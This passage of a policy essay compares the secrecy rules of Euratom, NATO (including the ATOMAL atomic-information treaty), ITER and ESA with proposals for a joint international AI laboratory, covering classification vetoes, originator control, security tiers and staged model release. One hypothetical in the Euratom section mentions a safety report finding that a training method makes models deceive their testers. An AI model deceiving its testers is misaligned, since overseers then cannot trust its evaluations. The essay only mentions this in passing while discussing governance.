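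An engineer who copied an AI developer's model and sold it would therefore face a criminal charge in any member state. The duty to prosecute does not cover a thief who has fled to a country outside the treaty, and the penalty would depend on which member brought the case. Article 194 also obliges Euratom's institutions, including its laboratories, to follow the security rules of the country where they are located.

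### Why a government might want the highest-grade rule

A government considering joint research has to worry that its partners will publish something that weakens its defences. Article 24 removes most of that worry because any member can keep a result secret, without winning a vote, once the Commission has given it a provisional security grade.

A member doesn't have to give reasons either, which may be the rule's greatest merit. Suppose a Euratom study of metal alloys happens to show how to detect a coating that one navy uses on its submarines. The Commission sees slight military interest and grades the study restricted. Only the navy's government knows it should be secret. If that government had to persuade a majority, it would have to tell the other governments about the coating or risk losing the vote. Under the highest-grade rule, it can get a higher grade by asking for one, without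 explaining why.

Publishing a dangerous result is also a worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because a government can release a result a year late but cannot recall it after publication. The difference could be large with AI, since a method for finding flaws in power-station software could spread worldwide within an hour of publication.

The rule also made the organization acceptable to states with their own military plans, such as France, which was working towards a nuclear weapon and tested one in 1960. The founders kept defence separate in other ways too. Euratom inspects nuclear materials to check that nobody diverts them from their declared use, but as Mathijsen explains, the inspections may not cover material that a state is preparing or storing for defence. An AI developer would face similar demands from members with large cyber forces, and those members might well stay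 out without something like Article 24. The developer would then have less money and talent, and some of the most capable governments would be outside its rules.

### How secrecy accumulates

The rule also makes it easy to keep harmless information secret. Suppose the Commission has provisionally graded a result that would in fact hurt nobody, and that each of n members independently asks to keep it secret with probability 0.1. The result is released only if every member lets it go, which happens with probability 0.9^n. The chance that it stays secret is therefore:

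1 − 0.9^n

If each member independently asks for secrecy on one harmless result in ten, the chance that at least one member will ask for it on a given harmless result is about 47% with Euratom's original six members and about 94% with 27. To lower that chance to 10% with 27 members, each could ask for secrecy on only about one harmless result in 250.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often governments ask for unnecessary secrecy. They also assume that each member decides independently. Real governments share intelligence and ask their allies for advice, so their requests would tend to fall on the same results, and fewer harmless results would stay secret. If all 27 members always gave the same answer, the chance of a harmless result staying secret would be 10%, the same as for a single member. If one government asked to keep everything secret, the chance would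 be 100%, even with only six members. The most cautious member's habits may therefore matter more than the number of members.

By the same arithmetic, the rule helps when a result is dangerous. If each member independently recognizes the danger with probability 0.3, at least one of six will do so about 88% of the time. With 12 members the figure is about 99%, so adding more gains little. But going from 12 members to 27 raises the chance of wrongly keeping a harmless result secret from 72% to 94%. On these assumptions, the highest-grade rule suits a small organization much better than a large one.

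Other parts of the system also favor secrecy. A member that misses the three-month deadline needs everyone's agreement to raise a grade later, so an undecided government has good reason to ask for a high one before then. Grades on research results have no expiry date, and later work based on a classified document inherits its grade. The instruction to classify only what is strictly necessary does little to restrain members, because Article 24 doesn't require them to show that their requests meet that standard.

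For an AI developer, the biggest loss might be in safety research. A report that a training method makes models deceive their testers would be useful to every company using the method, but it might also show an attacker how to produce such a model. If one of 27 members asked to keep the report secret, the companies would go on using the method without the warning.

Some of this is easy to fix. The founders could give every grade an end date, or let a large majority lower it instead of requiring unanimity. But each change would weaken the assurance that persuaded cautious members to join. A government that can be outvoted after five years will think about what its partners might release after that.

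### How much Euratom used the system

The best test would be to count how many results Euratom classified, how often members raised the Commission's grade, and how many secrets they later released. There seem to be no public figures for any of these, and the available evidence suggests that the system was not central to Euratom's early work.

Mathijsen discusses the sharing of research at some length but doesn't mention Article 24. The serious disputes he describes were commercial. Companies that did research under contract for Euratom wanted exclusive rights to what they found, because they thought payment of their direct costs was not enough. The Commission let some of them keep patent rights for non-nuclear uses, or certain exclusive rights outside Euratom's territory, but it would not let an inventor decide whether others in the member states could have a licence. Mathijsen saw no major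 difficulty in sharing results from Euratom's own research centre, which suggests that governments were not classifying many of them.

He was surveying everything from insurance to customs duties, however, and as an official he might have had reasons to avoid the subject of secrets. His account also covers only the first few years. Even if Euratom classified very little, its members may have been restrained or may simply have done their sensitive work at home. An AI developer that trained the most capable systems could not count on having so few dangerous results.

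Regulation No 3 has lasted. The European Commission's *Commission proposal on security measures applicable to classified information* (1992) proposed general secrecy rules for the European Communities, the forerunners of the EU. It left the regulation in place and took a different approach to everything else. The institution or state that produced a document would set its grade and could later lift it. Temporary grades would end automatically, and papers in the historical archives would go through a declassification procedure after 30 years. Galloway (2014) dates the EU's comprehensive framework for classified information to 2001.

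The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU, Euratom) 2015/444* (2015) sets the current rules for the Commission's secrets. It also leaves Regulation No 3 untouched and gives the originator control. The Commission can therefore lower the grade of a secret it creates under these rules, whereas under Article 24 it would need every member's agreement. Both systems keep the national veto on clearances, although a Commission official who fails a check can now ask for a hearing.

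*Legal provisions of COM(2022)119* (2022), on EU Monitor, sets out a proposal for common information-security rules in all EU institutions. The proposal again excludes Euratom classified information, which it defines by reference to the 1958 regulation. Some of Euratom's current work nevertheless falls under the general rules. According to the explanation of a new regulation on nuclear safeguards, also on EU Monitor, the 2015 decision will continue to apply to information acquired under that regulation. Safeguards are checks on nuclear materials and are not part of the research programme that Article 24 covers.

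EU officials have thus had several chances to extend the highest-grade rule to other secrets, but have never done so. They may have wanted to avoid reopening the Euratom Treaty. But the general rules also had to work for a growing membership and many more documents, and their drafters gave whoever created a secret the power to declassify it.

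## NATO and the case for pooling national secrets

Most of the secrets NATO handles belong to the states that supply them, whereas Euratom's highest-grade rule covers secrets that the organization discovers for itself. Norway, for example, has no obligation to send NATO headquarters a report on Russian submarines, and if it does, it keeps originator control over the report. Every member has promised to meet NATO's minimum standard for handling such reports.

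NATO's members have had a security agreement since January 1950. The current one, signed in Brussels in 1997, is only a few pages long. The detailed rules are in a separate policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, which the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, adopted in 2002 and revised in 2020. The Council can revise it again without asking any parliament to ratify the change.

### What the members promise one another

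The 1997 agreement covers classified information that NATO produces, information that a member submits to NATO, and information that one member gives another for a NATO programme, project or contract. Each member promises to protect this information, keep its security classification, use it only for the purposes of the North Atlantic Treaty, and not disclose it outside NATO without the originator's consent. A member can leave the agreement with a year's notice, but its existing obligations continue.

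Nobody promises to share anything. The agreement also leaves any two members free to exchange their own secrets under a separate deal.

Suppose Norway classifies a submarine report as secret and addresses it to NATO's naval planners. A Portuguese planner with the right clearance may read it if their work requires it. Norway can limit the readership further by choosing a higher classification or fewer addressees. If the planners later want to brief Japan on it, they have to ask Norway first.

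### The offices that run the system

As in the EU, each member's national security authority clears that country's nationals, so Norway has to accept Portugal's decision that a Portuguese planner is trustworthy. The authority also makes sure that the ministries, embassies and military units that hold NATO secrets are inspected.

The national authorities meet in the Security Committee, which answers to the Council. The committee reviews the policy, recommends changes and approves the more detailed directives that go with it.

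The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's international staff, coordinates the system from day to day. It periodically inspects how NATO's secrets are protected in member countries, at NATO's own headquarters and agencies, and in outside countries that have received NATO material. When a secret goes missing, the Office coordinates the investigation with the national authorities concerned.

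Inspections give an international staff an unusual view of how a member state protects NATO's secrets, but the inspectors have no general right to look at the state's other files. The Office can't fine a careless government or prosecute an official who leaks. Its findings matter mainly because other members can respond by sharing less information with that government. This sanction would be weaker in an AI developer that had already given each member a copy of its model's weights, because a government could keep using the copy it had.

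### Roberts's five features, checked against the 2020 policy

In 2002–03, Alasdair Roberts, a scholar of public administration then at Syracuse University, tried to reconstruct NATO's policy, which the Office of Security had refused to release in February 2002 although it was unclassified. Roberts worked largely from archived versions up to 1964 and from documents he obtained under Canada's access-to-information law, and he acknowledged that much of his assessment was speculative. He identified five features: breadth, depth, centralization, controlled distribution and personnel controls. Readers can now check these against the 2020 text, which is public.

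Roberts used "breadth" to mean that NATO's standards covered all sensitive information held anywhere in a member's government, including information that had nothing to do with NATO. Denmark had complained about this in 1955, and Italy had warned of constitutional difficulties. States that wanted to join the alliance felt the pressure most. In April 2002, according to a Romanian news report, a colonel from the country's intelligence service told senators that Brussels might become critical if they did not pass a secrecy bill within two weeks. They approved it quickly.

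The 2020 policy is narrower than the one Roberts described because its minimum standards apply only to NATO classified information. But it still assumes that each member has a national system with similar features, and most governments would find it easier to run one system than two. A treaty-based AI developer could unintentionally affect its members' secrecy laws in the same way.

Roberts used "depth" to describe NATO's habit of leaning towards secrecy in doubtful cases. Under the 1964 edition of NATO's policy, officials could grade information restricted even if disclosing it would not harm NATO's interests. Norway had proposed abolishing the grade in 1955 because its definition was so vague, and Denmark tried again in 1957, arguing that it encouraged people to classify too much. Most other members disagreed both times. The 2020 policy requires that disclosure of restricted information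 would be detrimental to NATO's interests or effectiveness. This corrects Roberts more on the wording than on the substance, since an embarrassing audit could meet that test, as could a report that an AI developer's newest model had failed its safety checks.

The new text largely confirms what he wrote about centralization. Each member must still put one authority in charge of NATO's secrets on its territory, and the Office of Security coordinates these authorities. Under the older rules, this authority also collected intelligence about spies and saboteurs. The two jobs are often still closely linked. In Denmark, for example, the domestic security service is the national security authority.

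Controlled distribution combines need-to-know with originator control, and Roberts was right on this point. If anything, he showed that the older rules went further than their name suggests. NATO treated even an unclassified document as the originator's property, and nobody could pass it outside the alliance's governments without consent. Under the 2020 policy, originators should state, where possible, a date or event after which a document's classification can be lowered or removed. This is useful, but the decision remains with the originators.

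Roberts also traced how these rules spread. In July 2000 the Council of the European Union agreed to comply with NATO's policy as part of a cooperation agreement, and in March 2001 it adopted security regulations that reproduced NATO's rules. This helps explain why originator control is prominent in the EU's general system but absent from Euratom's much older one.

The last feature is personnel controls, which begin with a background investigation before anyone sees a secret. Britain accepted this practice only under American pressure. NATO's early policy required unquestioned loyalty, and a reasonable doubt was enough to disqualify someone from a clearance. Some of the criteria were in a confidential 1961 supplement that Roberts could not obtain. Under the more measured test in the 1997 agreement, a clearance depends on whether access would create an unacceptable security risk, taking into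 account the person's loyalty and trustworthiness. The agreement keeps the background investigation and the home government's power to decide.

Roberts mainly objected that citizens could not read rules that might bar them from a government job or from seeing a document. He followed the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who argued that a government can justify keeping secrets only if the public can debate the rules for keeping them. NATO has met part of that demand by making the policy public. An AI developer could publish its own policy from the start with little risk, since an attacker learns almost nothing from the definition of "secret".

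### War plans, intercepted signals and atomic information

Three kinds of material that pass through NATO fall outside the general policy and have their own rules. They include some of the most sensitive secrets that allies share.

One NATO secrecy regime covers information from the American plan for nuclear war, which NATO still labels US-SIOP after the Single Integrated Operational Plan that the United States maintained from the early 1960s until 2003. Special procedures dating from 1971 govern its handling within NATO. Another regime covers signals intelligence, which is gathered from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It follows a separate policy of NATO's Military Committee. Little about either regime is public.

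Much more is known about the third, which covers atomic information and is called ATOMAL after the word stamped on the documents. It is based on a treaty of June 1964, whose English text is in Overheid.nl's *Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag* (1964), part of the Dutch government's database of laws. The treaty replaced an agreement of June 1955, for which UK Parliament's *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1955) lists all fifteen NATO members at the time. The Dutch database showed the 1964 treaty as still in force in December 2025.

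### What the United States decides under ATOMAL

The treaty defines "atomic information" from the United States as whatever the American government has designated as Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, two categories of nuclear secrets in American law, and the allies have no say in that designation.

The United States agrees to supply such information "from time to time", and only if it determines that doing so will promote its own defence and security without unreasonable risk. It must also consider the information necessary for one of four purposes:

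- developing defence plans;
- training people to use atomic weapons and defend against them;
- judging what an enemy could do with such weapons;
- developing aircraft, missiles and other delivery systems that fit the weapons they are to carry.

A technical annex lists thirteen types of information that the United States may, but need not, share. They include the number, location and explosive power of weapons available to NATO, the damage those weapons do, and their safety features. The last item covers anything else that the United States considers necessary to support NATO and that its law allows it to transfer. The annex, as printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (*Overeenkomst tussen Staten die partij zijn bij het Noordatlantisch Verdrag*, 2020), also bars the United States from using the agreement to share information about military reactors or naval nuclear propulsion, or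 to transfer atomic weapons or their non-nuclear parts.

Suppose the Dutch air force has to train crews to handle an American bomb, and the United States agrees to supply the bomb's safety instructions, which are classified secret. The United States sends the instructions to NATO, which may forward them to the Netherlands unless the United States has specified otherwise. Only people working on that NATO mission may read them. If a Belgian squadron needs the same instructions, the Dutch may send them back to NATO, but they need American authorization to give them directly to Belgium.

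Article VI lets the United States tighten these terms at any time. It can limit how widely any of its information is shared, specify which categories of people may see it, and impose any other restrictions it considers necessary. This power overrides the rest of the treaty, including NATO's permission to pass information to its members.

Under the security annex, however, a responsible authority of each person's own government investigates them and decides whether to clear them, so Dutch officials rather than American ones clear the Dutch crews. The annex also lets only a member state's own nationals see the information that state holds, so a cleared Belgian on exchange with the Dutch air force could not read the Dutch copy. The United States must therefore rely on the Dutch government's judgment of its own people, unless it uses Article VI to exclude a whole category of them.

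The United States keeps control of the documents it supplies after delivery. Nobody may change a document's classification without American approval. Recipients also need prior approval to copy a secret or top secret document or translate any part of it, except in an emergency, when they must tell the United States as soon as possible. Anyone who takes notes at an American briefing must mark and protect them like the original documents. Any special limits on a document also apply to extracts from it.

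By 31 March each year, every member that receives atomic information must send the United States a list of the documents it received in the previous year, with a record of where each one went. It must also certify that staff have physically checked every document it is accountable for. If any are missing, the report must explain what investigators found and what the member has done to prevent another loss. These reports go through NATO's Secretary General, who also gets enough information from the United States to identify each written communication of atomic information. NATO's central staff can therefore know which communications exist without reading all of them.

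NATO's security inspectors visit each recipient at least once every twelve months. They must report within thirty days, and the Secretary General makes a copy of the report available to the United States. The recipient then has thirty days to report what it has corrected, and unresolved disputes go to the Council. American security teams may also examine firsthand how NATO's agencies and the member states protect the material, in cooperation with the national authorities. The annex calls these visits reciprocal, but it expressly gives access only to the American teams.

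Article VII may be the most demanding clause for an organization that does research. If a member makes an invention or discovery because of atomic information it has received, it must make the invention available to the United States for defence purposes without charge.

The other members may share as much of their own atomic information as they think necessary, under later agreements on the same or similar terms. This would somewhat reassure Britain or France, which have nuclear weapons, but it means little to most members because they have almost no atomic information to share.

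The treaty is also hard to relax. Members must always protect atomic information at least as strictly as NATO's rules required when the treaty took effect in March 1965, so the Council could not loosen the rules for this material when it rewrote the general policy. Members can end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, and even then they must keep protecting the information they have received. The United States does not need to end the treaty to stop sharing, because it can stop sending documents while the treaty is in force.

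The ATOMAL rules are a stricter form of ordinary originator control. Norway decides whether to share its submarine report and who outside NATO may see it. For atomic information, the United States also gets a yearly inventory, copies of the inspection reports and free use of resulting inventions. The owner sets the strictest terms for the material its allies would find hardest to get elsewhere.

### Why states accept these terms

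The best argument for pooling secrets in this way is that states have done it for more than seventy years. NATO began with twelve members and now has thirty-two, including nuclear powers, a country with no army, and some states that have come close to fighting one another. They have been willing to share their best intelligence because each government can still limit who sees its secrets, refuse the next request, and prevent its partners from lawfully releasing them. Few would have put that intelligence into a common archive that a majority could open.

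The arrangement also lets trust grow gradually. A government can share one report with a new ally, see how the ally handles it, and then decide whether to send another. If an ally's politics change, the others can quietly share less with it without calling a vote to expel it. Euratom can't adjust like this because its Commission must send a classified research result to every member at once.

Small states also gain from originator control. Portugal can't watch every submarine in the North Atlantic, and if it were entitled to everything Norway knows, Norway would probably write less down. Under originator control, Portugal at least gets what Norway is willing to send. A small state's contributions also have the same legal protection as a large state's, although the ATOMAL terms are far from equal.

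NATO's long record of pooling secrets shows that governments find the bargain acceptable, but not that the secrets stayed secret or how much members held back. Spies have worked inside NATO. An alliance could also follow these rules perfectly for decades while its strongest member shared very little, and the other delegations would have trouble telling.

Under NATO's approach, a member can refuse to let others see intelligence it has supplied, which would be a serious weakness for a joint AI developer. NATO's members can do without a particular secret because each has its own forces and intelligence, but the members of a joint AI developer would depend on one system that they had paid for together. A delegate voting on whether to deploy it would need to know what it could do, and a member whose intelligence service had supplied the crucial test results could refuse to let the delegate see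 them.

### Who would be the originator of a jointly trained model?

NATO's rules work best when a secret has an identifiable source. The Norwegian report, for example, has an author, a date and a government responsible for it. An AI developer's main secrets would have no such source, because engineers from a dozen countries would create them together on computers that all the members had helped to buy.

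The simplest answer is that the developer itself is the originator of the weights. NATO already treats itself as the originator of its own papers. Its definition of an originator includes an international organization under whose authority someone produces information, and the staff who write an alliance plan do not write it for their home countries. Under the same rule, a government could not claim the weights just because its citizens had written the code or the data centre was on its territory.

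But then someone has to consent on the developer's behalf. In NATO that would normally be the Council, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a release. The ATOMAL annexes show how slow this can be. The American treaty record, *Agreement Between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty* (1964), dates the Council's declassification of the security annex to March 1998 and of the technical annex to May 2000. Members had kept a list of security procedures confidential for more than thirty years and a list of topics secret for almost thirty-six. They may have had reasons to wait, or perhaps nobody asked sooner. A developer that copied this arrangement would share Euratom's difficulty in releasing anything but lack its guarantee that every member sees the results.

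Ownership gets more complicated when members supply the data and models used in development. State A might provide a classified collection of software flaws for training a model to defend computer networks. State B might provide secret data on pathogens, and State C a powerful model for the developer to build on. In a written report, an editor can mark each paragraph with its source and cut the one that A wants to protect. Nobody can do this with model weights, because training spreads the influence of A's data across billions of numbers, mixed with the influence of everything else.

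If the founders applied the ATOMAL rule on extracts to weights, the finished model would carry the restrictions of A, B and C. Each of the three could then block its release, and perhaps its use by the other members. A government could gain a veto over a very expensive model by contributing one small secret file. That government's bargaining power would also grow during training, because reliably removing the file's influence would probably require retraining the model.

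C's position would be even stronger. Companies in a few countries own today's most capable models, so a government able to offer one might well ask for terms like those the United States obtained in 1964. It could decide who works with the model, inspect the other members' security and claim free defence use of whatever the engineers discovered. The treaty would call the result a joint system, but the other members would be closer to licensees.

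The founders could avoid some of this by refusing any training material that comes with originator control. A member would have to give up its veto over the resulting model before the engineers used its data. The developer would lose some valuable data, because A's intelligence service would sometimes prefer not to share its collection of flaws. Testing is easier, because A could keep its collection, run the developer's model against it on a secure computer and report only the score, so that none of A's data entered the weights. The score might still need protection, but the council could ask for it as a condition of A's help.

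Originator control would work much better for the developer's security office than for its laboratory. If A's intelligence service sends a warning about a plot to steal the weights, the warning has an obvious owner, but it is not obvious who owns the weights.

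## The case for open research with a closed tier

Disputes over who owns a secret matter less to an organization that has few secrets. Supporters of the fourth view would therefore have the organization publish research by default and keep only dangerous work in a closed tier. They accept that a developer can't publish the weights of a model that helps people make pathogens, but they don't think this justifies hiding the developer's translation software or its method for detecting when a model lies.

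### Qualified openness at ITER and the European Space Agency

ITER, the fusion project in southern France, was set up under a 2006 agreement among China, Euratom, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Article 10 requires it to publish its scientific results or make them widely available "after a reasonable period of time", which allows it to obtain patents or similar protection first. ITER may delay publication for this purpose, but the article gives no security ground for withholding a scientific result altogether.

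ITER's members, unlike CERN's, also promised to use technology that they generate or receive under the agreement only for peaceful purposes. The promise doesn't cover technology they developed independently. If the members of an AI developer made a similar promise, none of them could lawfully use a shared model to attack a neighbour's power grid, though the other members might have trouble proving that one had.

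The European Space Agency's 1975 convention commits the agency (ESA) to cooperation in space "for exclusively peaceful purposes". Article III requires ESA to publish scientific results or make them widely available after the scientists responsible for an experiment have had first use of them. A member need not share information it obtained outside ESA if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

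That exception protects secrets the members already have. In 2002 they also signed an agreement with ESA on protecting and exchanging classified information, which lets the agency work on projects with a secret part. One such project is Galileo, the EU satellite navigation system that ESA helped develop. Anyone with a phone can use its open signal, but only government-approved users can use its encrypted service.

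"Peaceful purposes" has been interpreted broadly, however. Space lawyers commonly take "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military", which allows military reconnaissance satellites. At ESA's ministerial council in Bremen in November 2025, governments pledged a record €22 billion or so. Without amending the convention, they committed more than €1 billion of it to European Resilience from Space, a programme meant to serve security and defence users as well as civilian ones.

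Governments that wanted ESA to do defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine only had to agree on what its existing convention allowed, because there was no clause to repeal. ESA still has a duty to publish scientific results, but that duty would be hard to extend to reconnaissance images. An AI developer's founders would do better to define the closed tier by something measurable, such as what a model can do in a test, than by the purpose of the work.

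### Two tiers of research

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has produced the fullest plan of this kind for AI. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) proposed a European laboratory with two security tiers and estimated its cost at €31.5 billion over three years. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) then worked out the laboratory's research structure, boards and membership. It presented the design, which followed five months of research, as a starting point for debate.

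Most of the laboratory's work would be in the lower tier. This would include interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, and many practical applications. Private companies could join as partners. Juijn and colleagues suggest three kinds of work for the upper tier:

- models whose capabilities exceed risk thresholds set by the laboratory;
- a unit that collects reports of AI threats from companies and other outsiders, assesses them and alerts the responsible authorities;
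- some defensive programmes, such as automated cybersecurity, that may use sensitive information.

Juijn and colleagues take their security levels from RAND, an American research organization, which ranks protection by the attackers it would probably stop. The lower tier would use levels 1 and 2, which are enough to stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. The upper tier would use level 3, which protects against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4, which protects against most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. Level 5 is meant to stop most of those powers' top-priority operations, which have budgets of roughly $1 billion each. Juijn and colleagues would move to level 5, or add a third tier, if the research became valuable enough to attract such attacks.

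Waiting until after a theft to improve security may be too late, because the laboratory could not regain sole possession of its results. A government that spent $1 billion to steal the main results of a €31.5 billion programme would get them for about a thirtieth of the price.

The tiers would also differ in who does the work. Petropoulos and colleagues model most programmes on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. A programme director with a large budget and few restrictions would coordinate universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier programmes would almost always use in-house teams, often in secure premises, with very little outside collaboration. Some harmless work would also be done in-house because it needs a team that stays together for years, so outsiders could not assume that every in-house programme was secret.

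Splitting the work this way has a political advantage. Each member wants some of the money spent on its own territory, and the open programmes can spread across many countries while the sensitive work stays in one central facility.

### Who decides what goes in the upper tier

Take a proposal to build a model that finds flaws in hospital software. Under the blueprint, the programme director would spend three months refining it with a panel of independent experts. The panel would recommend whether to go ahead, and the laboratory's leadership would then place the programme in the upper or lower tier.

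An Executive Director would lead the laboratory, with four other directors responsible for research, infrastructure, security and operations. The Executive Director could appoint, overrule and dismiss the other four, so in practice one person could decide what the laboratory keeps secret.

The Executive Director would answer to a Member Representative Board, which would appoint them and could replace them. Each full member would have one political representative on the board, and the European Commission might also have a seat, with a tie-breaking vote. Votes could partly reflect how much each country had paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would also approve significant decisions about scaling up and releasing models.

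The national representatives would not decide which tier each programme belongs in. Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep politicians out of daily operations, partly because a government with influence over programme funding might favour its own industries. Similarly, a minister could ask for a programme to be closed to protect a company at home. The drawback is that the representatives would learn about the laboratory's work mainly from quarterly reports written by the people they are supposed to supervise.

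The Mission Alignment Board, one of two boards of independent experts, would audit the laboratory's most strategic decisions and publish part of its findings, without interference from management. It would also write a plan for changing the laboratory's governance as AI improves. The plan might specify what a model would have to be able to do before most staff needed security clearances.

The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on enlarging and releasing models, and the Executive Director would have no authority over it. The board would help the leadership write the laboratory's safety and security framework, share responsibility with the Director of Security for making sure staff follow it, and then audit their compliance, so it would be checking its own work. Giving the audits to the Mission Alignment Board would be an easy improvement.

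### What different members could see

The founding members would be EU countries and their close partners, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would be full members, with a vote and access to the upper-tier models. Partial members would pay much less and have access only to lower-security work, such as non-sensitive foundational research and products that run on the laboratory's servers. A member that shared technology without permission could lose access to sensitive work or, in the worst case, be expelled.

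Juijn and colleagues add that any government wanting access to upper-tier research would have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements, and perhaps standards for the rule of law. Neither report explains what would happen to a full member that failed to meet them. A country with poor security might pay its share and vote on whether to release a model that it was not allowed to examine. The laboratory could let that country's representative read the test results on site without taking a copy.

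Partial members and the public would still get some information. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to disclose its models' capabilities and goals, even for models still in training, and to publish safety assessments. They take these ideas, along with protection for whistleblowers, from a joint proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy researcher Dean Ball. These disclosures would address much of Kokotajlo's complaint about secret training. But partial members would have to trust the laboratory's results, because they could not run their own tests on upper-tier models.

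### Three stages of release

The same reasoning applies to finished models. While they were fairly harmless, the laboratory would publish their weights so that small companies and researchers could build on them. Once open release became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms in exchange for funding. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights to itself and let customers use the model only through its own servers.

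Each stage gives the laboratory more control. It can't withdraw a model that anyone can download. It can cancel a firm's licence, but each licensed firm is another place where a thief could copy the weights. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer the same day.

Each stage could also bring in more money than the last. Open weights earn nothing directly, licences would help pay for research, and Petropoulos and colleagues think revenue from the servers could exceed what the programmes cost. Their initial budget covers only three years, so a laboratory worried about funding after that would have a financial reason to judge its models too dangerous to give away.

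The blueprint suggests sharing any surplus among the member countries, but their representatives would vote on releases, so they would then be tempted to let revenue influence their votes. It would be safer for the experts to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone estimates what it could earn. The blueprint also protects open work by promising that at least 25% of spending on computing and staff will go to foundational research. That would fund the research but wouldn't guarantee that it gets published.

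### Secret weights in a visible project

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, draws the line in a different place. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a civilian project that would gradually merge the most advanced AI work of many companies and countries. He would like the United States to lead it and eventually every country to take part. The partners would work on four tasks, roughly in this order:

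1. They would design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They would pool their safety research and agree on how to make AI more capable without losing control of it.
3. They would use their combined computing power and engineers to train systems far more capable than people.
4. They would share the benefits with the world, sometimes through weaker versions of the models.

Brundage puts security first because thieves would otherwise take whatever the partners built next. He wants the project to reach RAND's security level 5 before it scales up, a much stricter requirement than that of Juijn and colleagues.

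Brundage would keep the model's weights secret, because they can't be secure otherwise, but not the project as a whole. The data centre's design is different from the weights, because outside experts can find its weaknesses only if they know something about it. A hidden project would also look like an attempt to race ahead, and rivals would respond by racing harder. His test of success is whether the world can be confident that nobody could remove the weights without "a highly visible series of decisions" involving many people.

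Outside scientists could still study the most advanced models, either on site or through software that let them examine a model without copying it. Brundage notes that most independent interpretability research uses published models that lag somewhat behind the best, while companies keep research on the best ones in-house. A joint project could give many more people access than a company worried about its competitors would.

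This version has a practical advantage over closing whole programmes because a security officer can identify a file of weights and count the machines that hold it. The boundary of a "sensitive programme" is much harder to define, especially when its engineers mix with other staff.

Training methods are the difficult part, because if everyone in the project knew every method, one defector could help an outside group catch up. Brundage therefore suggests dividing knowledge of the methods among separate teams, so that each leak would reveal only some of them. He wants to try this on a small scale first, because the division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. In that case, he says, the partners might have to rely on having more computing power than anyone else.

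The division would also weaken one of his safeguards. He wants staff to be able to expose false claims by the leadership about who has access to the technology or what they can do with it. But the less each engineer knows about other teams' work, the fewer engineers can tell that a claim is false.

He leaves two other boundaries unsettled. He suggests that the US National Security Agency might regularly test the project's defences, but admits that this could lead to capture by "the national security state". His definition also excludes military work, yet he considers letting the project develop defensive military technology. Given ESA's experience, founders should probably expect governments to ask for that, and every defence project they accept would add to the closed tier.

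### The comparison with biological laboratories

Biologists have long published research on pathogens that they keep locked up. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, as a model for rules and decision-making. According to a summary on the news site PYMNTS, the paper also compares a joint laboratory with a purely national "AGI Manhattan Project", and discusses how to prevent leaks and respond to global threats that might emerge from the research.

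Biological containment is a good comparison for a closed tier. Laboratories keep a virus in high containment because of the harm it can do, but scientists can still publish a study of how it spreads. An AI developer could likewise restrict access to a model and publish what its testers learned.

The comparison with biological laboratories works less well for theft. Airlocks and protective suits mainly prevent accidents, whereas an AI laboratory also has to stop deliberate copying by people who are allowed inside. Containing a virus also doesn't settle what a paper about it should include, since a detailed method can help someone else make it.

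### What the European Commission has set up

The phrase "CERN for AI" has had official backing since 2024, when European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. What followed was quite different from the think tank's laboratory.

In February 2025 she announced InvestAI, which included a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. The Commission called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". That November it launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a virtual institute designed to bring together computing power, data, money and researchers to use AI in science. The pilot had about €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which was about a three-hundredth of what Juijn and colleagues wanted for their laboratory.

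Neither was set up as a treaty organization with its own closed tier. But Horizon Europe projects already follow a version of open research with exceptions. Researchers must make their peer-reviewed papers open access immediately, and should make their data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Their work must focus on civil applications. Applicants assess their own proposals for security problems, and the Commission can order further checks. Projects that involve classified information must follow the EU's security rules.

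These rules are useful for thousands of separate grants, most of them harmless, but they would poorly suit a single laboratory training a hazardous model, because much of the danger might appear only after the money had been spent.

Petropoulos and colleagues also recommend building within EU law, through a Joint Undertaking (a kind of public-private research body) rather than a new treaty organization like CERN. The EU's supercomputing undertaking, EuroHPC, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty can take years. But a Joint Undertaking's promise of openness would be weaker. EU ministers create the body by regulation and can amend that regulation without every member's consent, so a single small country could not protect the duty to publish the way it can at CERN.

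### Drawing the line from inside

Only someone who knows what a result contains can judge whether it is safe to publish. Outsiders can see that a result has been withheld, but not whether it describes a weapon or an embarrassing failure.

Under the blueprint, the leadership makes its main decision before most of the results exist. Suppose the hospital software programme starts in the lower tier, and in its third year the team discovers that its model can also break into power stations. By then, researchers at nine universities have the training code. Moving the programme to the upper tier would stop them from receiving the next version, but they would still have the code that produced this model.

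Thresholds for models would catch some of these cases if someone tested for the right ability in time. Petropoulos and colleagues give no procedure for moving a whole programme up after it has started, or back down when the danger has passed. Euratom's system is slower but handles timing better in one respect, because its Commission classifies individual results after researchers have produced them.

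The opposite mistake is to keep harmless information secret. Petropoulos and colleagues say that hiding information without a clear security reason should be a warning sign serious enough to end a programme, but people outside the upper tier can't tell whether the reason is clear.

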